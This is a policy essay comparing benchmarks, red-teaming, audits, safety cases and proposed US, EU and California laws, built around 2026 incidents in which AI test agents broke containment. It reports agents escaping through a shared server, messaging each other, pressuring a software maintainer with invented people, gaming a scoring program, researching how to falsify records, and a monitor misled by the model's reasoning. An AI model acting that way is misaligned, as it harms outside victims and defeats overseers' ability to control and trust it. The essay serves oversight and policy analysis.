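AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in the test mentioned earlier, in which agents acted against real people. The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, so no agent escaped containment. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent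 tester disclosed similar cases on the same day.

### The model and its surroundings

Model M's developer would run the same kind of risk when it tested an unfiltered Model M on the 100 hacking exercises. The developer's claim to the regulator covers only the version on sale, so the regulator could fully verify the claim and still have no say over the tests.

The test conditions contributed a great deal to the attacks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's instructions had a mistake that made agents think there was no permitted solution. OpenAI later repeated its tests with the instructions and supporting software that customers get, and attacks on outside systems fell to less than 1% of their previous rate.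 OpenAI calls this result preliminary.

How often the attack occurred also depended on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the worst AISI run from the same point many times. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 carried on even after learning that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

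Early accounts of such incidents can be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had written that everything they saw was a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdraws this and faults the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and for being willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

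None of the four regimes governed these tests, so what each would have done is guesswork. But the companies have published unusually detailed records, which make some guesses much better than others.

### What a benchmark would have recorded

ExploitGym is a benchmark, so a regulator that relied on scores would have received one, but that score could have understated or overstated the agents' ability. If all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 78%, and a law barring models that score above 80% would never bar any. The agents also worked out how to produce the answers that the scoring program looked for without doing the tasks. They didn't use this method because they expected the program to check their records. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check, so the method would have worked if they had used it, and a regulator would have mistaken cheating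 for skill.

Even an accurate score would have come too late to prevent the attack, because the regulator would have seen it only after the test.

A regulator could have used earlier models' scores, though. Developers had already measured those models' hacking skills, and a rule could have required a more strongly isolated network for any new model likely to match them. Like the EU's compute threshold, the score would have selected models for more care instead of clearing them for sale. This was probably the most useful role for a benchmark here.

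A propensity benchmark might also have given some warning. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, because nobody had thought to combine an impossible task with mixed signs of whether the targets were real.

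### Could red-teamers have found the weakness?

A red team hired to attack OpenAI's test environment would have looked at the shared server early, since it was one of the few things the agents could reach. The agents used several flaws in the server that its maker did not know about, so human specialists might have needed months to find them. The team could have searched faster with the research model, but might have caused the incident it was trying to prevent. AISI's agents targeted strangers even though its staff were skilled and had good intentions.

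Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a safer procedure that the company now asks outside testers to follow. Before a hacking test begins, the testers have the model try to break out of the test environment while people watch closely, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They also check that the task is solvable.

Red-teamers testing the models could easily have missed the behaviour. In AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its instructions in only 1 of 35 runs. At that rate, a team that ran the exercise ten times would have had about a three in four chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even if red-teamers had found the problem in the research model, a power to block sales would have made no difference, because OpenAI never intended to sell that model.

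These incidents can also count as successes for red-teaming. AISI argues that it exists to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use, and the tests did reveal something important about Mythos 5. It is better to discover this in a test than when a customer is using the model as an agent in a hospital. But the software maintainer and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to the worst outcome, and that human vigilance prevented it where no technical barrier reliably would have.

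### What an auditor would have seen

Anthropic's incidents would have been the easiest for an auditor to prevent. Anthropic had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment for protection, but neither it nor Irregular had verified that the environment was cut off from the internet. An auditor who asked for proof that the test machines could not load a web page would have quickly found the open connection.

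OpenAI's records contained several warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed or failed to act on:

- By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet through the shared server. At about the same time, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
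- On 5 July, after the server crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents got out again by another route.

An auditor working inside the company would have had six weeks to ask why agents meant to be isolated were writing to one another. An annual audit like the one Illinois will require would probably have come too late.

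A compliance auditor might also have approved of everything. Staff investigated the alert, repaired the server and told its maker about the flaw, which looks competent on paper. OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. An outsider who knew the system less well might not have seen it either.

Outside scrutiny clearly helped after the incidents. Anthropic found a fourth break-in, unnoticed since January, while collecting records for METR that its first search had missed. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. A company that accepted OpenAI's explanation might hide its answer keys better but leave the main motive for the attack in place.

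The investigation was still much narrower than an audit. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. An airline could not normally edit an air accident report in this way. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside the investigators' scope. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced their decisions on drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI's openness.

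The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and assess whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take months. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information.

### A safety case for the test

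If OpenAI had needed a safety case before it could start the test, it would have had to argue that the agents could not harm anyone outside. The argument would probably have included these claims:

| Claim | Reason to believe it beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can't reach the internet | Their machines had no direct connection | They went through the shared server |
| Each agent works alone | Each had its own sealed environment | About 1,200 exchanged messages through the same server |
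| Staff will stop a run that goes wrong | OpenAI had monitoring tools and an on-call team | Staff investigated the alert in June and let the run continue |
| The agents can solve the tasks as intended | Specialists wrote the tasks, though they warned that some might be impossible | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 |

The first two claims depended on the shared server, so one weakness was enough to defeat both. A good reviewer might have noticed this and asked for a second barrier, but a less careful one might have accepted the case because nobody knew about the server's flaws.

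The safety case would have been most useful after 26 May. An agent on the internet is a clear defeater for the first claim, and OpenAI would have had to answer it before running more tests. On 27 June the on-call team would only have had to see that a message board contradicted a written claim, rather than judge how much it mattered.

This assumes that people would have taken the document seriously. Staff who saw no need to stop the run might also have decided that the safety case still held, as people did with the Nimrod. Better monitoring may not solve the problem. OpenAI calculates that its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that calculation knowing what to look for. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 attack, the program missed it because the model's written reasoning led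 it to classify the targets as simulated.

Giving a regulator the power to refuse tests could also do harm. A test without the internet access that AISI allowed may make a model look less dangerous than it is. If the regulator stopped the test, the developer would know even less about what the model could do. The regulator should therefore require stronger containment as models become more capable, and approve tests quickly when the developer can show it has that containment.

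### The gap in the law before release

The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the EU's AI Act largely misses incidents of this kind. The Act requires testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, but it generally does not cover internal research models or pre-market testing. Article 2 supports his argument, since it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

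The Commission's one good reply would be that Article 55 tells providers of these models to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack, so OpenAI may have owed that duty for Sol. The reply is much weaker for the research model, which did most of the damage. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, considers the question of how far the Act covers a company's internal use of its models increasingly urgent.

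California's SB 53 goes further, because it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But its threshold for a catastrophe is about the same as Illinois's. The attack on Hugging Face was a kind of event the law covers, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

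SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. Most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify their own records, but lawyers could argue over whether fooling a scoring program falls into that category. The law gives no official the power to halt a test in either case. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

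Victims can still go to the police or sue, but computer crime laws usually depend on intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Victims also have to know they were attacked. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the company began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and sees no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, although Anthropic did search for incidents and told the organisations what it found. Legislators could close part of the gap with little effort by requiring any developer or tester whose model breaks into someone else's system to tell the victim and a regulator within days, however small the damage.

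### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's agents had also gone beyond their authorised scope in July. No American law required the company to run those tests, set a pass mark for them or allowed an official to forbid the release.

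OpenAI shelved a product but did not stop the ExploitGym run in June, even though stopping the run would have meant giving up far less. One possible reason is that a release has a date and somebody has to approve it, while a test continues unless somebody interrupts it. If that is right, regulators should also make starting a dangerous test a formal decision, with a named person accountable for it.

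Supporters of voluntary regulation can point out that OpenAI acted without waiting for an agency to read hundreds of pages. But the summer's publicity had given it unusual reasons for caution, and a competitor with the same test results could legally have released its model. Outsiders don't know how often GPT-6.1 Astra went outside its assigned task or what rate would have been acceptable, so they can't tell whether OpenAI would make the same decision again.

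### The four approaches compared

The answers to the five questions below take in the testing of a model as well as its sale.

| | Benchmark | Red-teaming | Audit | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Capability, or propensity in situations that someone has already thought of | What a particular team can make the system do | Whether the company or model meets stated criteria | Whether the evidence supports a claim that the risk is acceptable |
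| Who does the work? | The developer or regulator runs a fixed test | Skilled attackers, often with help from AI models | An outside auditor, whom the developer usually chooses and pays | The developer writes the case, and the regulator judges it |
| What counts as passing? | A score on the right side of a line | No serious finding after an agreed effort, or a repair for each one | A signed opinion that the criteria are met | An argument that persuades the regulator |
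| What does it assume? | The score tracks the harm, and the test is safe to run | The team resembles real attackers, and its attacks stay within bounds | The criteria are good, and the auditor sees the records that matter | The developer has listed the important hazards, and the regulator can recognise a bad argument |
| How does it fail? | Broken tasks or cheating distort the score in either direction, and the result comes after the test has done its damage | The team misses rare behaviour and clears a dangerous system, or causes harm itself | The auditor approves sound procedures that miss the danger, or arrives months late | People treat the case as paperwork and ignore new defeaters, or a cautious regulator blocks useful tests |

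## Combining the approaches in one regime

Each of the four approaches can catch something that another misses. A red team may find an attack that no benchmark covers, and an auditor may find an engineer's note that no red team would see. Most regimes now in force or in draft therefore combine several approaches. The combination adds more safety if the checks fail for different reasons.

### When three checks are hardly better than one

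Suppose a benchmark, a red team and an audit each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous models get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that in one case in ten the testers fail to bring out what the model can do, and this defeats all three checks. The benchmark score is too low, the red team concludes that the model is weak, and the auditor confirms that everyone followed the agreed procedure. Each check still misses 20% overall if it misses about 11% of the other cases. But all three together now miss

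0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 10%

of dangerous models, about twelve times as many as before. A fourth check with the same weakness would hardly change this figure, whereas halving the number of cases in which elicitation fails would cut it to about 5%.

Model M's testers could easily share a weakness. They all get their copy of the model from the developer, and the model may recognise all their tests. They may also design their tests around the same kind of novice. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists a greater diversity of approaches among the benefits of outside assessment, but an auditor who reruns the developer's tests with the same settings doesn't add to that diversity.

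A regulator could measure how often the checks fail together. Its engineers would train 40 models to hide their hacking ability and send them through all three checks as if they were ordinary products. The regulator could expect fewer than one of the 40 to pass all three undetected if the checks were independent, but about four given the shared weakness. The trial would provide little evidence about models that hide their skills in ways the engineers hadn't thought of.

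The rule for combining the results matters too. Suppose the checks are independent and each also objects to 10% of safe models.

| Rule | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one check can block the model | 0.8% | 27% |
| Two of the three must object | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| The benchmark selects models for review, and either of the other checks can then block them | 23.2% | 1.9% |

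The last rule catches the fewest dangerous models because the 20% that the benchmark misses go on sale without further examination. A regulator that uses a benchmark this way should set a low threshold. If the benchmark missed only 2% of dangerous models, the regime would clear about 6% of them, but it would also have to review many more safe ones.

### What each approach can contribute

A benchmark is therefore more useful for selecting models for review than for clearing them, provided other triggers catch what it misses. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, an expert group advising California in 2025 wanted to combine benchmark performance with other measures, such as the number of commercial users. A model that scores poorly but runs in thousands of hospitals would still get a review.

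Red-team results can serve as evidence in a safety case if a long search finds no way past the filters, or as defeaters if it finds one.

The auditor can then test the safety case by checking that the evidence is genuine, rerunning some of the tests with different methods, and concentrating on the sub-claims that would do the most damage if they were false. Finally, someone outside the company can write an opposing case.

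### Model M goes through the sequence

Suppose a regulator has published a rule that it will accept Model M only if the model helps novices disable fewer than 0.02 additional hospital networks a year. The regulator also pays red teams and auditors from a fund that all developers pay into.

| Stage | Who acts | What they hand over | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission to test | Developer | A short safety case for the hacking tests, covering containment | The regulator can refuse to let the tests begin |
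| 2. Trigger | The regulator's testers | A score on secret exercises, with ten attempts at each | A high score stops the developer from selling the model without a full review |
| 3. Red-teaming | Teams that the regulator assigns | A list of faults, sent to the regulator and the developer at the same time | The regulator can wait until new teams stop finding serious faults |
| 4. Safety case | Developer | The argument, with every red-team finding answered or left open | The regulator can return an incomplete case |
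| 5. Audit | An auditor that the regulator assigns | A signed opinion on each sub-claim, and a list of what the auditor could not check | The regulator can demand new evidence |
| 6. Opposing case | A separate outside team with the same access | The best argument against approval | The regulator can require an answer |
| 7. Decision | Regulator | A decision with published reasons, conditions and an expiry date | The regulator can refuse, and the developer can go to court |
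| 8. Sale | Developer | Incident reports and a sample of ordinary use | The regulator can suspend sales at once |

Model M solves 78 of the 100 exercises at the second stage, so it gets a full review. The red teams find 18 faults, the developer repairs them, and later teams find progressively fewer. The developer then submits its safety case, which gives an expected 0.01 attacks a year.

The auditor notices that the 300 staged attacks used plainly worded requests. The developer repeats the exercise with disguised requests, and the monitoring system misses 6 of the 300, or 2%. Even if the regulator accepts 2% as the true miss rate, the expected number of attacks is now 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year, which is no longer below the limit.

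The team writing the opposing case finds that the developer took its figure of 100 novices a year from police records that predate models like this one. If selling Model M leads another 100 people a year to try, the expected number doubles to 0.04. The red teams and the auditor had accepted the developer's figure because neither had a reason to study criminals' motives.

The regulator refuses a general release but lets the developer sell Model M to 50 security firms for six months under close monitoring. The firms' logs will provide evidence of how the model behaves in real work, which no earlier stage could supply.

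A sequence like this takes months and has more stages than any government now requires. Several stages could overlap, and a regulator could skip most of them for a model that scores low and has few users. Cutting the first stage would be unwise, because the agents in this year's incidents did their damage during tests.

### Regimes in which the developer sets the standard

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a safety case than any other regime in force. A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework, then give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model that justifies going ahead with it. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company shows that the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or that no qualified evaluator was available.

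But the company sets the acceptance criterion in its own framework and needs no permission to release the model. If Model M's developer had chosen a limit of 0.2 hospital attacks a year, it could have justified in its report a release that the regulator in the example would refuse. The AI Office can challenge such a limit, and the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider or require it to restrict or recall a model. The company can therefore release the model on the basis of its own written justification, and the regulator has to find any flaw in that justification later.

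The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires less argument. Its central duty, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, is for a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for its frontier models. *SB 53* allows the state's Attorney General to seek a civil penalty if the developer breaks the law. The law does not require an outside audit, and the developer sets the thresholds, so the outcome depends on whether the developer follows its own framework.

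When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that many frontier developers, including Anthropic, already followed. The law may therefore change little about how they work now, but it does stop a company from quietly abandoning a commitment when a competitor gets ahead. The company can still rewrite its framework openly.

### California's proposal to set the standard itself

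On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would replace much of this trust with state rules. The state would write the baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. The recommendations come from state agencies advised by four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor who designs regulatory systems for AI.

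Licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California would then have an audit regime in which the state, not the company, sets the acceptance criterion. No one can judge how strict it would be until the standards are written. A baseline standard could be "the developer must have a documented testing process" or "a novice must need at least four hours with the unfiltered model", but only the second specifies what Model M's auditor would have to measure.

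The proposals would also shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and require large developers to show that they can shut down their models. CalMatters reports that the proposals would let the state limit the use of AI to design AI. The proposals are not binding, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

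### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains both kinds of audit. A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large one would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, and would file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. It would send its reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first.

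The bill would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Congress would set this general test, and each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find the verifier's plan adequate before granting a licence.

A test that compares total benefits with total risk can be very permissive. Suppose Model M brought benefits worth $10 billion a year and had a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm would be $5 billion a year, so the model would pass. Its customers would get most of the benefits, while the risk would fall largely on people who never used it.

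The British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable applies to each additional safeguard. It would require Model M's developer to install a $10,000 filter that prevented $5 million of harm a year, whereas under the FRONTIER Act's definition the developer could argue that the filter was unnecessary because the model's benefits already outweighed the risk. A verifier trained in computer security also has no special ability to forecast a product's benefits, and might have to rely on the developer's figures.

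The test might not apply to the hospital attack at all. The bill uses the same threshold as Illinois, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and each attack in Model M's safety case does $50 million of harm.

### What happens after a bad assessment?

The FRONTIER Act would not require approval before a release. A verifier could recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. The bill would penalise a developer that didn't respond, but would leave the rules on when a developer must make a change to later regulations.

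If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. A provisional order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order would last 90 days. Violating either could cost $10 million a day. At a hearing, the government would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence for its order.

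Anthropic's draft bill would make suspension harder. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the company's representatives had shown the draft to lawmakers by mid-October. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. An evaluator's finding would start the suspension process, but the department could not suspend a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

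This is quite different from what Anthropic seemed to offer in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared the company's policy framework with aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. It contrasted the framework with an OpenAI proposal under which an evaluator could not block a release. But an aircraft maker has to obtain approval before passengers board, whereas under the October draft the government would have to prove imminent danger.

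Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defends the court's role because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. The blogger Zvi, who quotes Cimino's statement in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that officials could abuse the power but thinks they must be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. California's recommendations take this view. The order would take effect at once, a court would review it afterwards, and it would have to be the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.

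Zvi has the better argument for a true emergency, provided the review is quick, because a week's delay could leave a dangerous model running, while a wrongful suspension of the same length would cost the company money. But July's attack on Hugging Face suggests that the choice between a minister and a judge may matter less than how soon either learns of the danger. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, when it was too late for a suspension to prevent it.

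Both federal proposals leave a wide gap below the catastrophic threshold. If Model M caused an expected 0.2 hospital attacks a year, or $10 million of harm, nobody could use the emergency powers against the model, even if a verifier wrote a scathing report. Publicity would be the developer's main reason to act.

| Regime | What mainly decides the outcome | Who sets the acceptance criterion | Who chooses the outside assessor | Who can suspend a model |
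|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, under the AI Act | The developer's written justification | Developer | Developer | European Commission |
| SB 53 | Whether the developer follows its framework | Developer | No assessor required | Nobody |
| California recommendations | Licensed auditors' tests against state standards | State | Developer, or possibly the state | State officials, with court review |
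| FRONTIER Act | A verifier's judgement, backed by emergency orders | Congress in general terms, with detail from verifiers and the Under Secretary | Developer, from a licensed pool | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | A registered evaluator's finding, then a court's ruling | The developer's framework in ordinary cases, the law for suspensions | Developer, from registered evaluators | A federal judge |

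In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a stricter combination, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A federal standards agency would write the criteria, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would verify that a developer met the standards before it released a model. Making release depend on the audit would close most of the gap, but it would also give developers more reason to seek out lenient auditors.

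### Private verifiers or a government licence?

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who attacked this summer's policy as licensing in all but name, made perhaps the best-known case against a government gatekeeper. In a 2025 paper he proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers would join voluntarily, and in return the law would protect them from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

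Part of his argument is that private organisations can hire specialists and change their tests faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation. If several compete, one that relies on outdated tests can lose business without the whole system failing. A single licensing office could also delay every product, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 made that last worry more concrete, although commentators drew different lessons from it. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that Congress urgently needed to write a proper federal framework.

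The FRONTIER Act adopts much of this approach but makes verification compulsory for the largest firms. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the Act's plan for a competitive marketplace of verifiers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an OpenAI executive endorsed the plan for third-party reviews. Ball now works at OpenAI. These supporters have commercial or professional interests in the arrangement, though that does not make the argument wrong.

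As with other audits, the weak point is that developers would choose and pay the verifiers. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, according to CalMatters. Anthropic's Cimino says the company is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to meet the standard. This is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because serious failures are rare. If a careless verifier has a 1% chance each year of being exposed by a disaster, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without being exposed. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proved wilful misconduct. Without such protection, few firms might be willing to sign an opinion, but a cap on damages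 would give them more reason to be careful than near-total immunity does.

The regulator therefore has to check verifiers' work more often than disasters expose their mistakes. The bill helps by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. California's advisers suggest considering whether the state should assign auditors to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment. Private verifiers could then compete on accuracy, and Ball's specialists would keep their role without depending on the companies they judge.

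California's advisers would also fund a public computing service through a surcharge on auditors' fees. The service may be worthwhile, but the surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one, so a charge on developers' revenue would be a better way to pay for it.

### Should evidence come before firm rules?

Supporters of SB 53 have a respectable reason for letting developers set their own standards at first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) developed the "trust but verify" approach, which Ziosi and colleagues defend in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They argue that a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risks, so that later laws can be based on evidence.

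Officials have kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act although it fits the industry less well each year, which is a good example of what Ziosi and colleagues fear. But a policy of gathering evidence needs an end point, because otherwise companies can always ask for another year of study. Ziosi and colleagues agree that SB 53 should not be the last step. Legislators could commit in advance to a further step, for instance setting a binding containment standard if agents escape from two more tests.

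The evidence also has to reach people who can use it. SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risk from California's public-records law, partly to protect sensitive information. Most of what outsiders know about this year's attacks comes from reports that the companies, the victims and invited investigators chose to publish. A regulator could keep the details of an exploit secret and still publish how many incidents each developer had, how long the developer took to notice them, and which safeguards failed.

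Federal law could interrupt this experiment. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits or incident reports. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same areas. With one national rule, companies would not have to satisfy several sets of auditors. But that burden would fall on only a handful of very rich firms, and comparing different state rules could show which kind of audit finds the most problems.

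In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate to make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted the government to set binding standards, arguing that companies can't be trusted to write their own. That may be unfair to some companies, but even an honest developer has a reason to choose a criterion that its next product can meet.

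### Do costly duties protect the incumbents?

Audits have large fixed costs. A $1 million audit takes 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. Big developers can also hire lawyers to influence the rules, and might book the few qualified auditors before a newcomer can. On this view, it is suspicious that Anthropic has drafted a bill and OpenAI has supported audits. NetChoice, a technology industry group, has a different complaint. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it called the audit rules in an earlier draft of the federal legislation "aggressive" and worried about trade secrets.

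The usual answer to the incumbency argument is to exempt small firms. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one of the Act's sponsors as saying that it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. A developer counts as very large only if, over three years, it has both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. For a company of that size, a few million dollars a year for verification is a minor expense, so the argument has little force against this part of the bill.

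The exemption creates a different problem, because a company can be dangerous before it has customers. Suppose a start-up spends $12 billion on a frontier model and uses it only for its own research. Without revenue, it would not count even as a large developer, so it would need neither the compliance audit nor the licensed verifier. Anthropic's June framework avoids this gap by covering a developer of very large models if it has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

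The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. That protects small firms from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but if better methods made dangerous models much cheaper to train, only Congress could extend the duties to their developers. A sensible rule would base the duties on what a model can do and use public money to pay for small developers' assessments.

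### Can a weak assessment be worse than none?

Some critics worry more about false reassurance from assessments than about their cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Model M is dangerous, and an assessor flags only 20% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A clean report lowers that probability only to about 9%. If hospitals respond as though it had fallen to 1%, and stop preparing for attacks, the assessment may do more harm than good.

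A clean audit report can also weaken the pressure for better rules. Legislators who have required an audit may feel they have dealt with the problem, and a company accused of carelessness can point to the auditor's approval. Zvi objects to Anthropic's draft partly for this reason. He thinks it would mean settling for a weak federal compromise just as political support for a strong one is growing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI is more generous, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

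Weak audits can give false comfort, but governments need not wait for perfect assessors, because a weak audit that forces a company to keep records may make a better one possible later. The regulator can limit the false comfort by requiring every report to list on its first page what the assessor did not test, and by publishing how often assessors miss dangerous models planted among ordinary ones. A hospital that knew an assessor missed four dangerous models in five would probably keep running its emergency drills.

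The law can also avoid rewarding a weak assessment. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June framework that complying with federal rules should not in itself give a company immunity or create a presumption against its liability. This is a better principle than Ball's, which gives developers legal protection in exchange for certification, at least until assessors have a record of catching dangerous models. A developer that might still have to compensate a hospital has a reason to look for faults its assessor missed.
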